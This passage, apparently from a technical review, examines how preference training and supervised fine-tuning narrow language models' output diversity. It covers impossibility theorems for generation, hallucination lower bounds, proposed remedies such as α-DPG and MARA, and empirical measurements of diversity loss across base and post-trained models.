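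A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 are valid. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. At β = 5, 97% of its probability is on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 100, 99.6% is on 000 alone. The effective number of sequences falls from about 22 to 1, whereas filtering out the base model's invalid sequences would leave about 7.

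All nine valid sequences have the same reward here, and training includes a KL penalty, yet the model collapses. The version of this restricted model that best covers the filtered distribution is valid only about 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. This trade-off between validity and breadth comes from the model's limited memory, since the rule for validity is known exactly. Large language models have far more memory, but they may still be unable to match some filters exactly. Dymetman also found that a model with enough memory could collapse at large β, because the early push towards validity narrowed its outputs too quickly.

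Researchers disagree about how much the choice of divergence matters. The usual objective minimises KL(π‖π*), the reverse KL, which heavily penalises putting probability on bad answers but only lightly penalises leaving out good ones. Kruszewski and colleagues see this as the main source of lost diversity, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that changing the divergence is a key remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that if a model is flexible enough to match its target, either direction of KL gives the same result. Dymetman's example shows why the choice can matter when the model can't match its target.

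### Narrow examples and direct comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the probability of the demonstrations rather than amplifying a reward. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model, so the best fit reproduces the distribution of the data. If every demonstration about mice recommends traps, the best fit gives no probability to sealing holes, even though nobody judged that answer to be bad. Likewise, if every refusal in the safety data has the same wording, the model learns to give little probability to other ways of refusing. In practice, training never quite reduces these probabilities to zero, and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others, so the narrowing is less complete than in the best fit.

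This narrowing comes from the training data, because a single demonstration for each prompt contains no information about the other acceptable answers. If developers instead sample answers from the base model, discard the invalid ones and fine-tune on the rest, the best fit gives the valid answers the same relative proportions as in the base model, so supervised fine-tuning can preserve breadth.

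For each pair in which annotators preferred y to y′, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_0(y')}\right]\right),$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With many judgements of each pair, the optimum is the same as for RLHF, so DPO amplifies majorities in the same way. But if a pair has only one judgement, the recorded preference is 100% to 0%. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, and has no finite optimum. If the rejected answer was valid but slightly worse, DPO keeps pushing it down until training stops or the effects of other examples counteract the push.

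The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. Both answers can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. In both RLHF and DPO, annotators' preference for typical text would shift probability toward answers that were already common.

### Rewarding validity without ranking valid answers

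Several research groups have changed the objective so that it doesn't concentrate probability on one valid answer. The table shows how some of their targets apply to the four answers, using the same base model for each target.

| Target | A | B | C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimum, β = 10 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 2.11 |
| Soft Preference Learning, with a power of one half | 54% | 30% | 16% | 2.69 |
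| Filtered base model | 40% | 33% | 27% | 2.96 |
| Probability proportional to reward, with D's reward set to 0 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 2.99 |
| Equal probability for all good answers | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 |

Kruszewski and colleagues train a model towards the filtered base model. Their method, α-DPG, uses a setting, α, to adjust how heavily training penalises producing invalid answers compared with missing valid ones. They tested it on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They measured how often one attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 256 attempts did, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 200 test problems.

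GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did much better than the starting model on single attempts when trained without a KL penalty, but the starting model overtook it once both had 16 attempts. On one problem, the GRPO model produced the same proof 16 times. With α = 0.25, α-DPG solved more problems in 256 attempts than any other method tested, and still beat the starting model on single attempts. With α close to 1, it matched the ordinary methods on single attempts but lost much of its advantage at 256 attempts.

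GX-Chen and colleagues aim to make all good answers equally likely. Their method, MARA, sets a threshold for "good" and raises the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives. In the example, B's reward would become 1.02 and C's 1.04, just enough to offset their lower base probabilities. When they repeated the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often.

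The results for chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real users' prompts and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave. The base model averaged 4.0, ordinary reinforcement learning 3.9 to 4.0, and two versions of MARA 4.1 and 4.6. The gain to 4.1 is within the margin of error. MARA also scored higher on a reward model that wasn't used in its training. However, its answers were still less varied than the base model's on a measure of difference in meaning.

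Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch of samples. This cancels the advantage that answers get from appearing more often, and makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward. They tested this method on puzzles with a known, finite set of correct solutions and measured the share of those solutions that a model found. That share rose from 16% to 44% for puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. The method is harder to apply to open-ended chat, where two answers are almost never identical, because it requires some way to decide which answers count as the same.

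Other methods avoid this problem. *Escaping the Mode* trains a model to put several answers in one response, which improved diversity and recall on medical diagnosis and question answering. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards variety only among outputs that pass a quality threshold, so a model can't earn the reward by switching languages or rambling. If developers know what distribution of answers they want, they can reward a model for matching it. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this by counting sampled answers.

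Greater coverage can weaken validity. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method follows the checker less strictly than ordinary reinforcement learning does. They see little risk in this for proofs, where Lean rejects any mistake, but more when developers use such methods to make a model follow a policy. For example, a user who asks how to get rid of mice has no checker to reject an occasional suggestion to put out an open saucer of poison.

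## Whether the theorems apply to a fine-tuned language model

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when nobody doubts which answers are valid, so a fall in diversity doesn't show that the impossibility theorems are the cause. Anyone who thinks they are needs an argument along these lines:

1. No generator can be both valid and fully broad for every target language in a non-identifiable collection.
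2. A fine-tuned language model is a generator that learns under the conditions of that theorem.
3. Safety fine-tuning makes the model more valid.
4. Therefore, safety fine-tuning must make the model less broad.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if all three premises were true. Premise 1 rules out having both properties in full, but a generator that falls short on both may be able to improve one without reducing the other. For example, if it can output half of K and many invalid strings, it could drop the invalid strings and keep its half of K. The argument must also assume that the base model can't improve in this way. The premises have problems too.

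### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Premise 1 is a theorem, but it shows only that every generator fails on some target in the collection, which need not be the target a developer cares about. On the integer list, for example, the generator that outputs the smallest number seen and everything above it fails only if K is ℤ. A failure can also be as small as one missing string.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, point out that the adversary can simulate the generator before choosing the target and the order of the examples. Nobody wrote web text to defeat a particular training algorithm. The theorem also holds for random examples, but the target and the distribution can still be the worst for that generator.

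A defender of the argument can reply that human language is richer than the regular languages, which are already non-identifiable, and that developers can't check whether their own case is easy. This is a good reason not to promise both validity and full breadth, but it gives no reason to expect a loss in any particular model.

### Finite models and finite data

Premise 2 is literally false, because a language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length. With 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, so K is finite too. A learner can identify any finite language by always guessing the set of strings it has seen so far, but nobody could collect enough examples to do this here. It is therefore reasonable to treat K as infinite and ask how many examples a generator would need.

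The answers are discouraging. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, study finite lists of candidates, on which even exact breadth is eventually possible. They ask how many distinct examples guarantee valid output for every target and every order. For m regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognisable by a machine with s states, it is enough to see

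$$2^{\,s^{m}}$$

examples. Three languages with ten states each give 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, and Arenas and colleagues prove that some lists really do need numbers that grow in this double-exponential way.

For context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matched brackets, no algorithm can compute how many examples are enough, even for two candidates. The proof turns any program into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps. The adversary can show all the shared strings before revealing which language is K, so the generator needs more than 2ᵗ examples. An algorithm that computed a sufficient number could therefore decide whether the program halts, which is impossible in general.

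Li and colleagues show that every countable list has a generator for which the number of examples it needs depends on the target, K, but not on the order of the examples. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that an algorithm can't always achieve this if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. Either way, a developer who doesn't know K can't work out when the generator has received enough examples.

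These results concern validity alone, without requiring breadth. They also describe worst cases and allow no errors after the required number of examples. Language models learn to write mostly acceptable text from far fewer than 10³⁰¹ examples, so either ordinary language must be easier than the worst case or tolerating some errors must make the task much easier. Panigrahi and colleagues note that the field has mostly studied what is computable at all, and they call for a theory of generation with limited computing resources.

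### A written policy and many prompts

The learner in the theorem sees valid examples of a fixed, unknown K and gets no feedback. In safety fine-tuning, the developer writes the policy, can revise it, and pays graders to label bad answers as well as good ones. Kalavasis and colleagues expect such labels to help with both validity and breadth, and they call their impossibility result "*not* a dead end". Their view is nearly the opposite of conclusion 4.

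The best reply is that neither the policy nor the labels settle every case in advance. Premise 2 is therefore somewhat persuasive for cases near the boundary of the policy, and more persuasive for facts, since no developer can write down everyone's birthday.

Butoi and Cotterell state that their results assume that K is one of the candidates, every string is either in K or out of it, every candidate is infinite, there are finitely many candidates, and feedback is truthful. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for fine-tuning. A revised policy may match none of the candidates that a model can represent, helpfulness comes in degrees, and graders make mistakes.

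The basic theorem also concerns one language without prompts. A theorist can add prompts by treating each prompt-answer pair as one string, and Kalavasis and colleagues report that most of their results extend to this setting. Butoi and Cotterell find that prompts leave their upper limits for regular languages unchanged. But coverage of all pairs is different from diversity on one prompt. A model with one good answer to every possible prompt would produce infinitely many valid pairs but always give the same advice about mice. Another model might lack exact breadth only because it omits one valid answer to a prompt that nobody uses.

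### "Valid" and "broad" change meaning

A standard language model gives every string within its length limit a probability above zero. Its support therefore contains all of K and everything outside it, so the model has full breadth but no validity in the sense of premise 1. Fine-tuning with finite rewards leaves the support unchanged, so the safety-tuned model is no more valid in this sense than the base model. Premise 3 is true only if "more valid" means producing invalid outputs less often.

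| | In premise 1 | In premise 3 and the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | No invalid string has a probability above zero | Sampled answers are rarely invalid |
| Breadth | Every unseen string of K has a probability above zero | Sampled valid answers are varied |
| Effect of safety fine-tuning | None on either | More validity, and perhaps less breadth |

The strict definitions can arguably apply to the system that users see, because top-p sampling and similar rules remove some outputs entirely. But these rules can remove good answers even when the developer knows K exactly.

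Theorists often describe results about support or density in practical terms. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* calls the tension between validity and breadth "central to practical LLM design". Panigrahi and colleagues link their error rates and densities to hallucination and mode collapse in the most advanced models. Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination makes breadth possible and that developers can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it. But density doesn't depend on how often each string appears, so it doesn't measure how varied a chatbot's answers to one prompt will be.

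The argument would need a version of premise 1 for probabilities. Kalavasis and colleagues pose as an open question how much of the target's probability a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. If it may repeat its training examples, it need not miss any in the limit. Suppose the examples are independent draws from a distribution on K, and the generator only outputs strings from those examples. It never makes an error, and the total probability of the strings it hasn't seen, called the missing mass, shrinks to zero as the training set grows. With finite data, however, the generator has to leave out the unseen strings or try to guess them.

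### The version that survives

A consistent version of the argument can use a probability threshold. Call an answer reachable if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. An answer exactly at the threshold has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Breadth is then the number of valid answers within reach, and the argument becomes:

1. If training can't distinguish some valid answers from some invalid ones, it can only make both groups more likely or both less likely.
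2. The base model can reach answers in both groups, and the fine-tuning data don't distinguish them.
3. Fine-tuning puts the invalid answers out of reach.
4. Therefore, it also puts the valid answers in the other group out of reach.

Suppose a model can give 100 answers to the question about mice, 90 of them valid. Eighty of the valid answers are clearly fine, and the other ten recommend putting poison in a box that a child can't open. The ten invalid answers recommend a box that a child *can* open, and the training labels don't distinguish the two kinds of box. Removing all the invalid answers then leaves only 80 valid ones, so a model that keeps all 90 valid answers also keeps the ten dangerous ones.

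Better labels would reduce this loss, and the argument doesn't imply any loss among the other 80 answers. If fine-tuning also stopped the model from recommending traps, something else would have to explain it, such as small differences in reward.

### Why calibrated models must guess

Claims about arbitrary facts give the clearest example of valid and invalid outputs that a model can't distinguish. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider claims about who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. They call such claims factoids, whether true or false. In their idealised setting, each document contains at most one factoid, the training data contain no errors, and false factoids vastly outnumber true ones. The training data also give no reason to think one unseen factoid is more likely than another.

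Their result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies on average. If we take all the factoids that the model generates with probability z, their average probability in real text must also be z. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Suppose 20% of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. By a standard estimate due to Alan Turing, about 20% of the facts in future text will be new to the model.
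2. A calibrated model must then give at least about 20% of its probability to factoids it hasn't seen.
3. It can't tell which of these are true, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to hallucinations.

With n training documents, the following bound holds with probability at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{false factoids}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

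In this example, with a million documents and a million false factoids for every true one, a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time. Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be made much stronger in general. The bound doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules. It also gives little reason to expect models to invent article titles, because most real titles appear in many places.

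Giving up calibration isn't enough to escape. A model that always names the same lunch is badly calibrated and still almost certainly wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make this precise under most of the same assumptions. If at most M statements are true and the model hasn't seen u of all possible statements, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{probability given to unseen statements}\times\left(1-\frac{M}{\varepsilon u}\right).$$

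When u is very large, nearly everything new that the model produces is false. The model can avoid hallucination completely only by repeating its training data, which means losing all the true statements that the data omit.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that weren't in the training data closely tracked the share that human and AI judges said weren't reviews. This is a toy experiment. The theorem also treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which leaves out most of what makes language models useful. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can produce correct sums it has never seen. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback may also allow models to produce new statements with fewer hallucinations.

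### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts, to answers of "I don't know" and to errors of any kind. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. They imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and the other half are random errors. The language model can act as a classifier by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If this classifier is wrong with probability m, the model's own error rate satisfies

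$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution. The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- **It accepts some errors.** The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least their share of all errors.
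- **It rejects some valid texts.** If these have total probability q in the training distribution, the model must give at least q − δ to the texts below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest goes to errors.

Each half of the test counts for half of m, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects the true date along with the others, which makes m = 1/2. If the only valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", and δ = 0, the bound is 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

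Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the error rate that is close to the share of training examples whose prompt appears only once with an answer. If that share is 20% for birthdays and there are 100 million training examples, a calibrated base model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

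Li and colleagues found lists on which a generator can eventually be valid even though no algorithm can learn to classify strings reliably. This doesn't contradict the new bound, because their generator can limit its output to a narrow, safe part of K, while a model with small δ can't drop the rest of its training distribution.

The bound is less informative for safety, partly because it assumes that all the training data are valid, whereas web text contains plenty of harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful also follows rules much more often than birthdays do. If a model can learn those rules well enough to make m small, the bound forces few errors, and the cases that remain difficult are those near the boundary.

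### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system could look up some questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and otherwise reply "I don't know". If the model in the birthday example always replied "I don't know", it would never be wrong, but it would also never give a birthday. If the training data always supplied a date, the model's δ would be 1, so the bound would fall below zero.

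How much breadth abstention costs depends on what the model would otherwise have said. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 40 of them, 60% confident on 30, and has a 1-in-365 chance on the last 30. If those confidences are accurate, the expected results are:

| Rule | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Answer if more than 50% confident | 56 | 14 | 30 |
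| Answer if more than 90% confident | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Abstaining on questions the model has little chance of getting right removes 30 errors and almost no correct answers. The stricter rule then removes 12 more errors, but also 18 correct answers. A model that knows more can answer more questions under the same rule, so the number of correct answers lost per error removed isn't fixed.

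Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence, t, in each test's instructions. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% confident.

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. OpenAI's GPT-4 results fit the idea that this involves giving up calibration. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, and post-training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration. However, calibration on an exam isn't quite the kind the theorems require.

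Many of the tests developers use reward guessing over abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Post-training aimed at these scores can therefore encourage a model to answer more questions and make more errors. This means premise 3 can't be assumed for post-training as a whole, even when "valid" means only that errors are rare.

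## How output diversity is measured and how far it falls

The theorems concern everything a generator could output, but experimenters usually have only a few dozen answers to each prompt and, for some models, the probability of each token. They compute several measures of output diversity from these data, and the measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

### Four measures and three answers

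Suppose a model answers the question about mice three times: "set snap traps along the wall", "set snap traps by the wall" and "keep the cereal in tins". The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The three answers contain 14 pairs of consecutive words, 11 of them different, so distinct-2 is 11/14, or about 0.79. Distinct-2 measures only wording. "Put out snap traps" and "use spring-loaded mousetraps" share no pairs and score the maximum of 1, although they give the same advice.

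Embeddings come closer to meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector e, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean embedding distance of n answers is

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

If the two answers about traps have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the answer about cereal, the average similarity is 0.5 and D is also 0.5.

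The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of answers. It arranges them in an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and takes the entropy of the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The score equals n, the number of answers, if they have nothing in common, and 1 if they are identical. Here it is about 2.1, because the two answers about traps count as little more than one.

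The branching factor uses the model's own probabilities. If H is the entropy of a whole answer and N is its length in tokens, then

$$B = e^{H/N},$$

which is the effective number of choices for each token. If an answer has two equally likely first words, each followed by two equally likely second words, B is 2. It is also 2 if there are four equally likely first words and each allows only one second word. A value close to 1 can still leave many possible answers. If B is 1.2 throughout an answer of 100 tokens, the effective number of answers is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, though many of these may differ only in wording.

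Distinct-n comes closest to measuring support, because it counts each phrase once no matter how often the phrase appears. But it covers only the phrases in the sample, and an answer with a probability of 1% has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten draws. The other three measures depend on probability, so rare answers barely affect them. If a model moved 0.1% of its probability from its usual answers to a million new ones, its support would grow by a million answers, but its effective number of answers would rise by only about 2%. None of the four can be used to measure density, which requires a list of valid answers to compare with the model's output. They also don't account for validity, so a model can raise its score by making mistakes.

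### The first evidence

In a 2022 post on text-davinci-002, Conjecture researchers also tested how consistently the model returned to its stock replies. When they changed words partway through its answer to "are bugs real?" and let it continue, it usually reached the same ending, that it was up to the individual to decide. The researchers called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures. They also found that the model generated random numbers fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, but much less evenly when the same code appeared in a chat.

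OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF, as a later correction to the post acknowledged. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that the company had used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. Conjecture still held that RLHF can have the same effect, and cited a model rewarded for positive sentiment that steered its stories towards wedding parties.

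Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared diversity more systematically in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), using measures of both wording and embeddings. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that RLHF reduced diversity in summarisation, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. Comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning does not count any diversity already lost during supervised fine-tuning.

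### The branching factor before and after post-training

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and drew 50 answers to each prompt. The tasks were answering exam questions, writing news articles, continuing stories, writing about a topic while avoiding banned words, and continuing strings of random characters. They also checked their results on Qwen and OLMo 2 models, and on summarisation and multilingual tasks.

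Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by 2 to 5 times. The reduction was greatest at the start of answers, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to about 1.2. For random strings, the average reduction reached about 10 times. OLMo 2 had the smallest reduction overall. Among the Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

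A model with a branching factor near 1 can still give some probability to other tokens, because Yang and colleagues computed the factor after top-p sampling with p = 0.9 had discarded the least likely ones. If one token has a probability of 91% and 90 others share the remaining 9% equally, their method gives exactly 1, whereas the full distribution gives about 2. They also warn that a sample of 50 answers misses rare branches, so their absolute figures are too low, though the ratios between base and post-trained models are more reliable. They prompted the post-trained models in the official chat format, so part of the difference from the base models may come from the format rather than the training.

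The branching factor usually also falls as an answer gets longer, even in base models and even after a random string. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own text. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from a model continuing its own text, while post-training lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early fall steeper.

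Another experiment tested whether a few opening words could narrow a base model's output. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model wrote most of each answer, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the post-trained 8-billion-parameter version supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early. The branching factor then fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions, although the base model's weights hadn't changed.

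Yang and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead to narrow paths that the base model already contains. The experiment supports this, but doesn't show how much of the usual reduction in diversity this steering explains. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, so it removed some branching directly, and its words may have determined the content of an answer as well as its style. Still, the base model's outputs became less diverse without it receiving any new labels on which answers were valid.

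Models differ in which training stage narrows their output most. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42%, and DPO reduced it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15% and 26%. In a separate set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or standard RLHF lowered it further to about 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more breadth. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras reported in 2026 that the stage responsible for the narrowing differs between model lineages.

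### Temperature and length

Raising the temperature is a poor way to increase diversity when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step. Conjecture found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to text-davinci-002's answer about bugs. At 1.9, the model produced nonsense before it produced a different sensible answer.

Base models are more sensitive to these settings. Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on science and mathematics questions at a restrictive setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) and a looser one (temperature 1, no cut-off).

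| Model | Cautious setting | Freer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The two 70-billion-parameter models are almost equally accurate at the cautious setting, but the base model makes many more errors at the freer one, so some of its extra variety must be errors. Comparing the models at the same temperature therefore doesn't hold validity constant. The smaller post-trained model also loses a fifth of its accuracy, so post-training doesn't always make a model insensitive to sampling settings.

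Distinct-n tends to fall in longer texts because common phrases recur. The branching factor averages over tokens, so a long answer can score lower just because more of its tokens come from the later, more predictable part. When Yang and colleagues controlled for this by cutting answers to equal lengths, models trained to reason at length still had lower branching factors than ordinary post-trained models, even near the start of the answer. Across their tasks and models, the correlation between the branching factor and distinct-n ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

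### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 answers per request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, reached 0.81. Two Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

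Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues reported with min-p sampling. Jiang and colleagues' answers were therefore more similar than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

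The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each answer. In data from 43 of the original models, 90% of answers mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest were scattered over many rare ideas. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the answers were still heavily concentrated on the river. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

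Newer models show little improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues studied 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's answers to the same request. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one because all the requests were for metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed how much the choice of measure matters. When they told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of all the answers, roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary, rose from 44 to 120. But when a language model sorted the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The share of the most common idea did fall, from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but it could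 classify fewer answers with the poet prompt.

Neither study has a human baseline. People also compare time to a river, so the models' preference for that metaphor may partly reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

These studies also can't show how far diversity fell during post-training, because they don't compare the models with their base versions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may produce similar output because they share data or were trained on other models' output, but they don't establish the cause. If either explanation is right, some of the lost variety isn't caused by any one developer's safety policy.

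### Counting useful alternatives

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, avoided raw similarity scores by asking whether a user who had seen one answer would benefit from seeing another. They judged 1,100 pairs of answers this way and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier, which agreed with their judgements on 79% of the remaining pairs. The classifier sorts k sampled answers into groups of equivalent ones. If cᵢ is the group that contains answer i, then

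$$\text{distinct}_k=\big|\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}\big|.$$

This is closer to a count of support than the embedding measures are, though only for the answers that appear in k draws. The benchmark also has a measure that combines variety with quality. Each answer gets a quality score from 1 to 10, but an answer equivalent to an earlier one scores 0. If sᵢ is the score of answer i, the utility of k answers is a weighted average in which later answers count for less:

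$$U=\frac{s_1+0.8\,s_2+0.8^2 s_3+\dots+0.8^{k-1}s_k}{1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots+0.8^{k-1}}.$$

The weights assume that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24 out of 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models on 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", sampling ten answers to each at temperature 1. The table shows some of their results.

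| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer than two distinct answers on average, and its utility was barely higher than that of a single perfect answer repeated ten times. Larger models in the same family were often, but not always, less varied. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave only 2.49 distinct answers. Eight of the benchmark's creators answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. They all worked or studied at the same institution, so people in general would probably vary more.

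The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers but had lower utility than GPT-4o, which suggests that many of those distinct answers were poor. However, the quality scores came from a reward model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that reward models agreed less with people when answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. A good but unusual answer could therefore get too low a score.

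West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models consistently did better than post-trained ones at tasks that require unpredictability: generating random numbers, playing rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing creatively. Post-trained models favoured 7 when generating random numbers and were almost completely predictable in some game states. Their creative writing favoured pleasantness over originality. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

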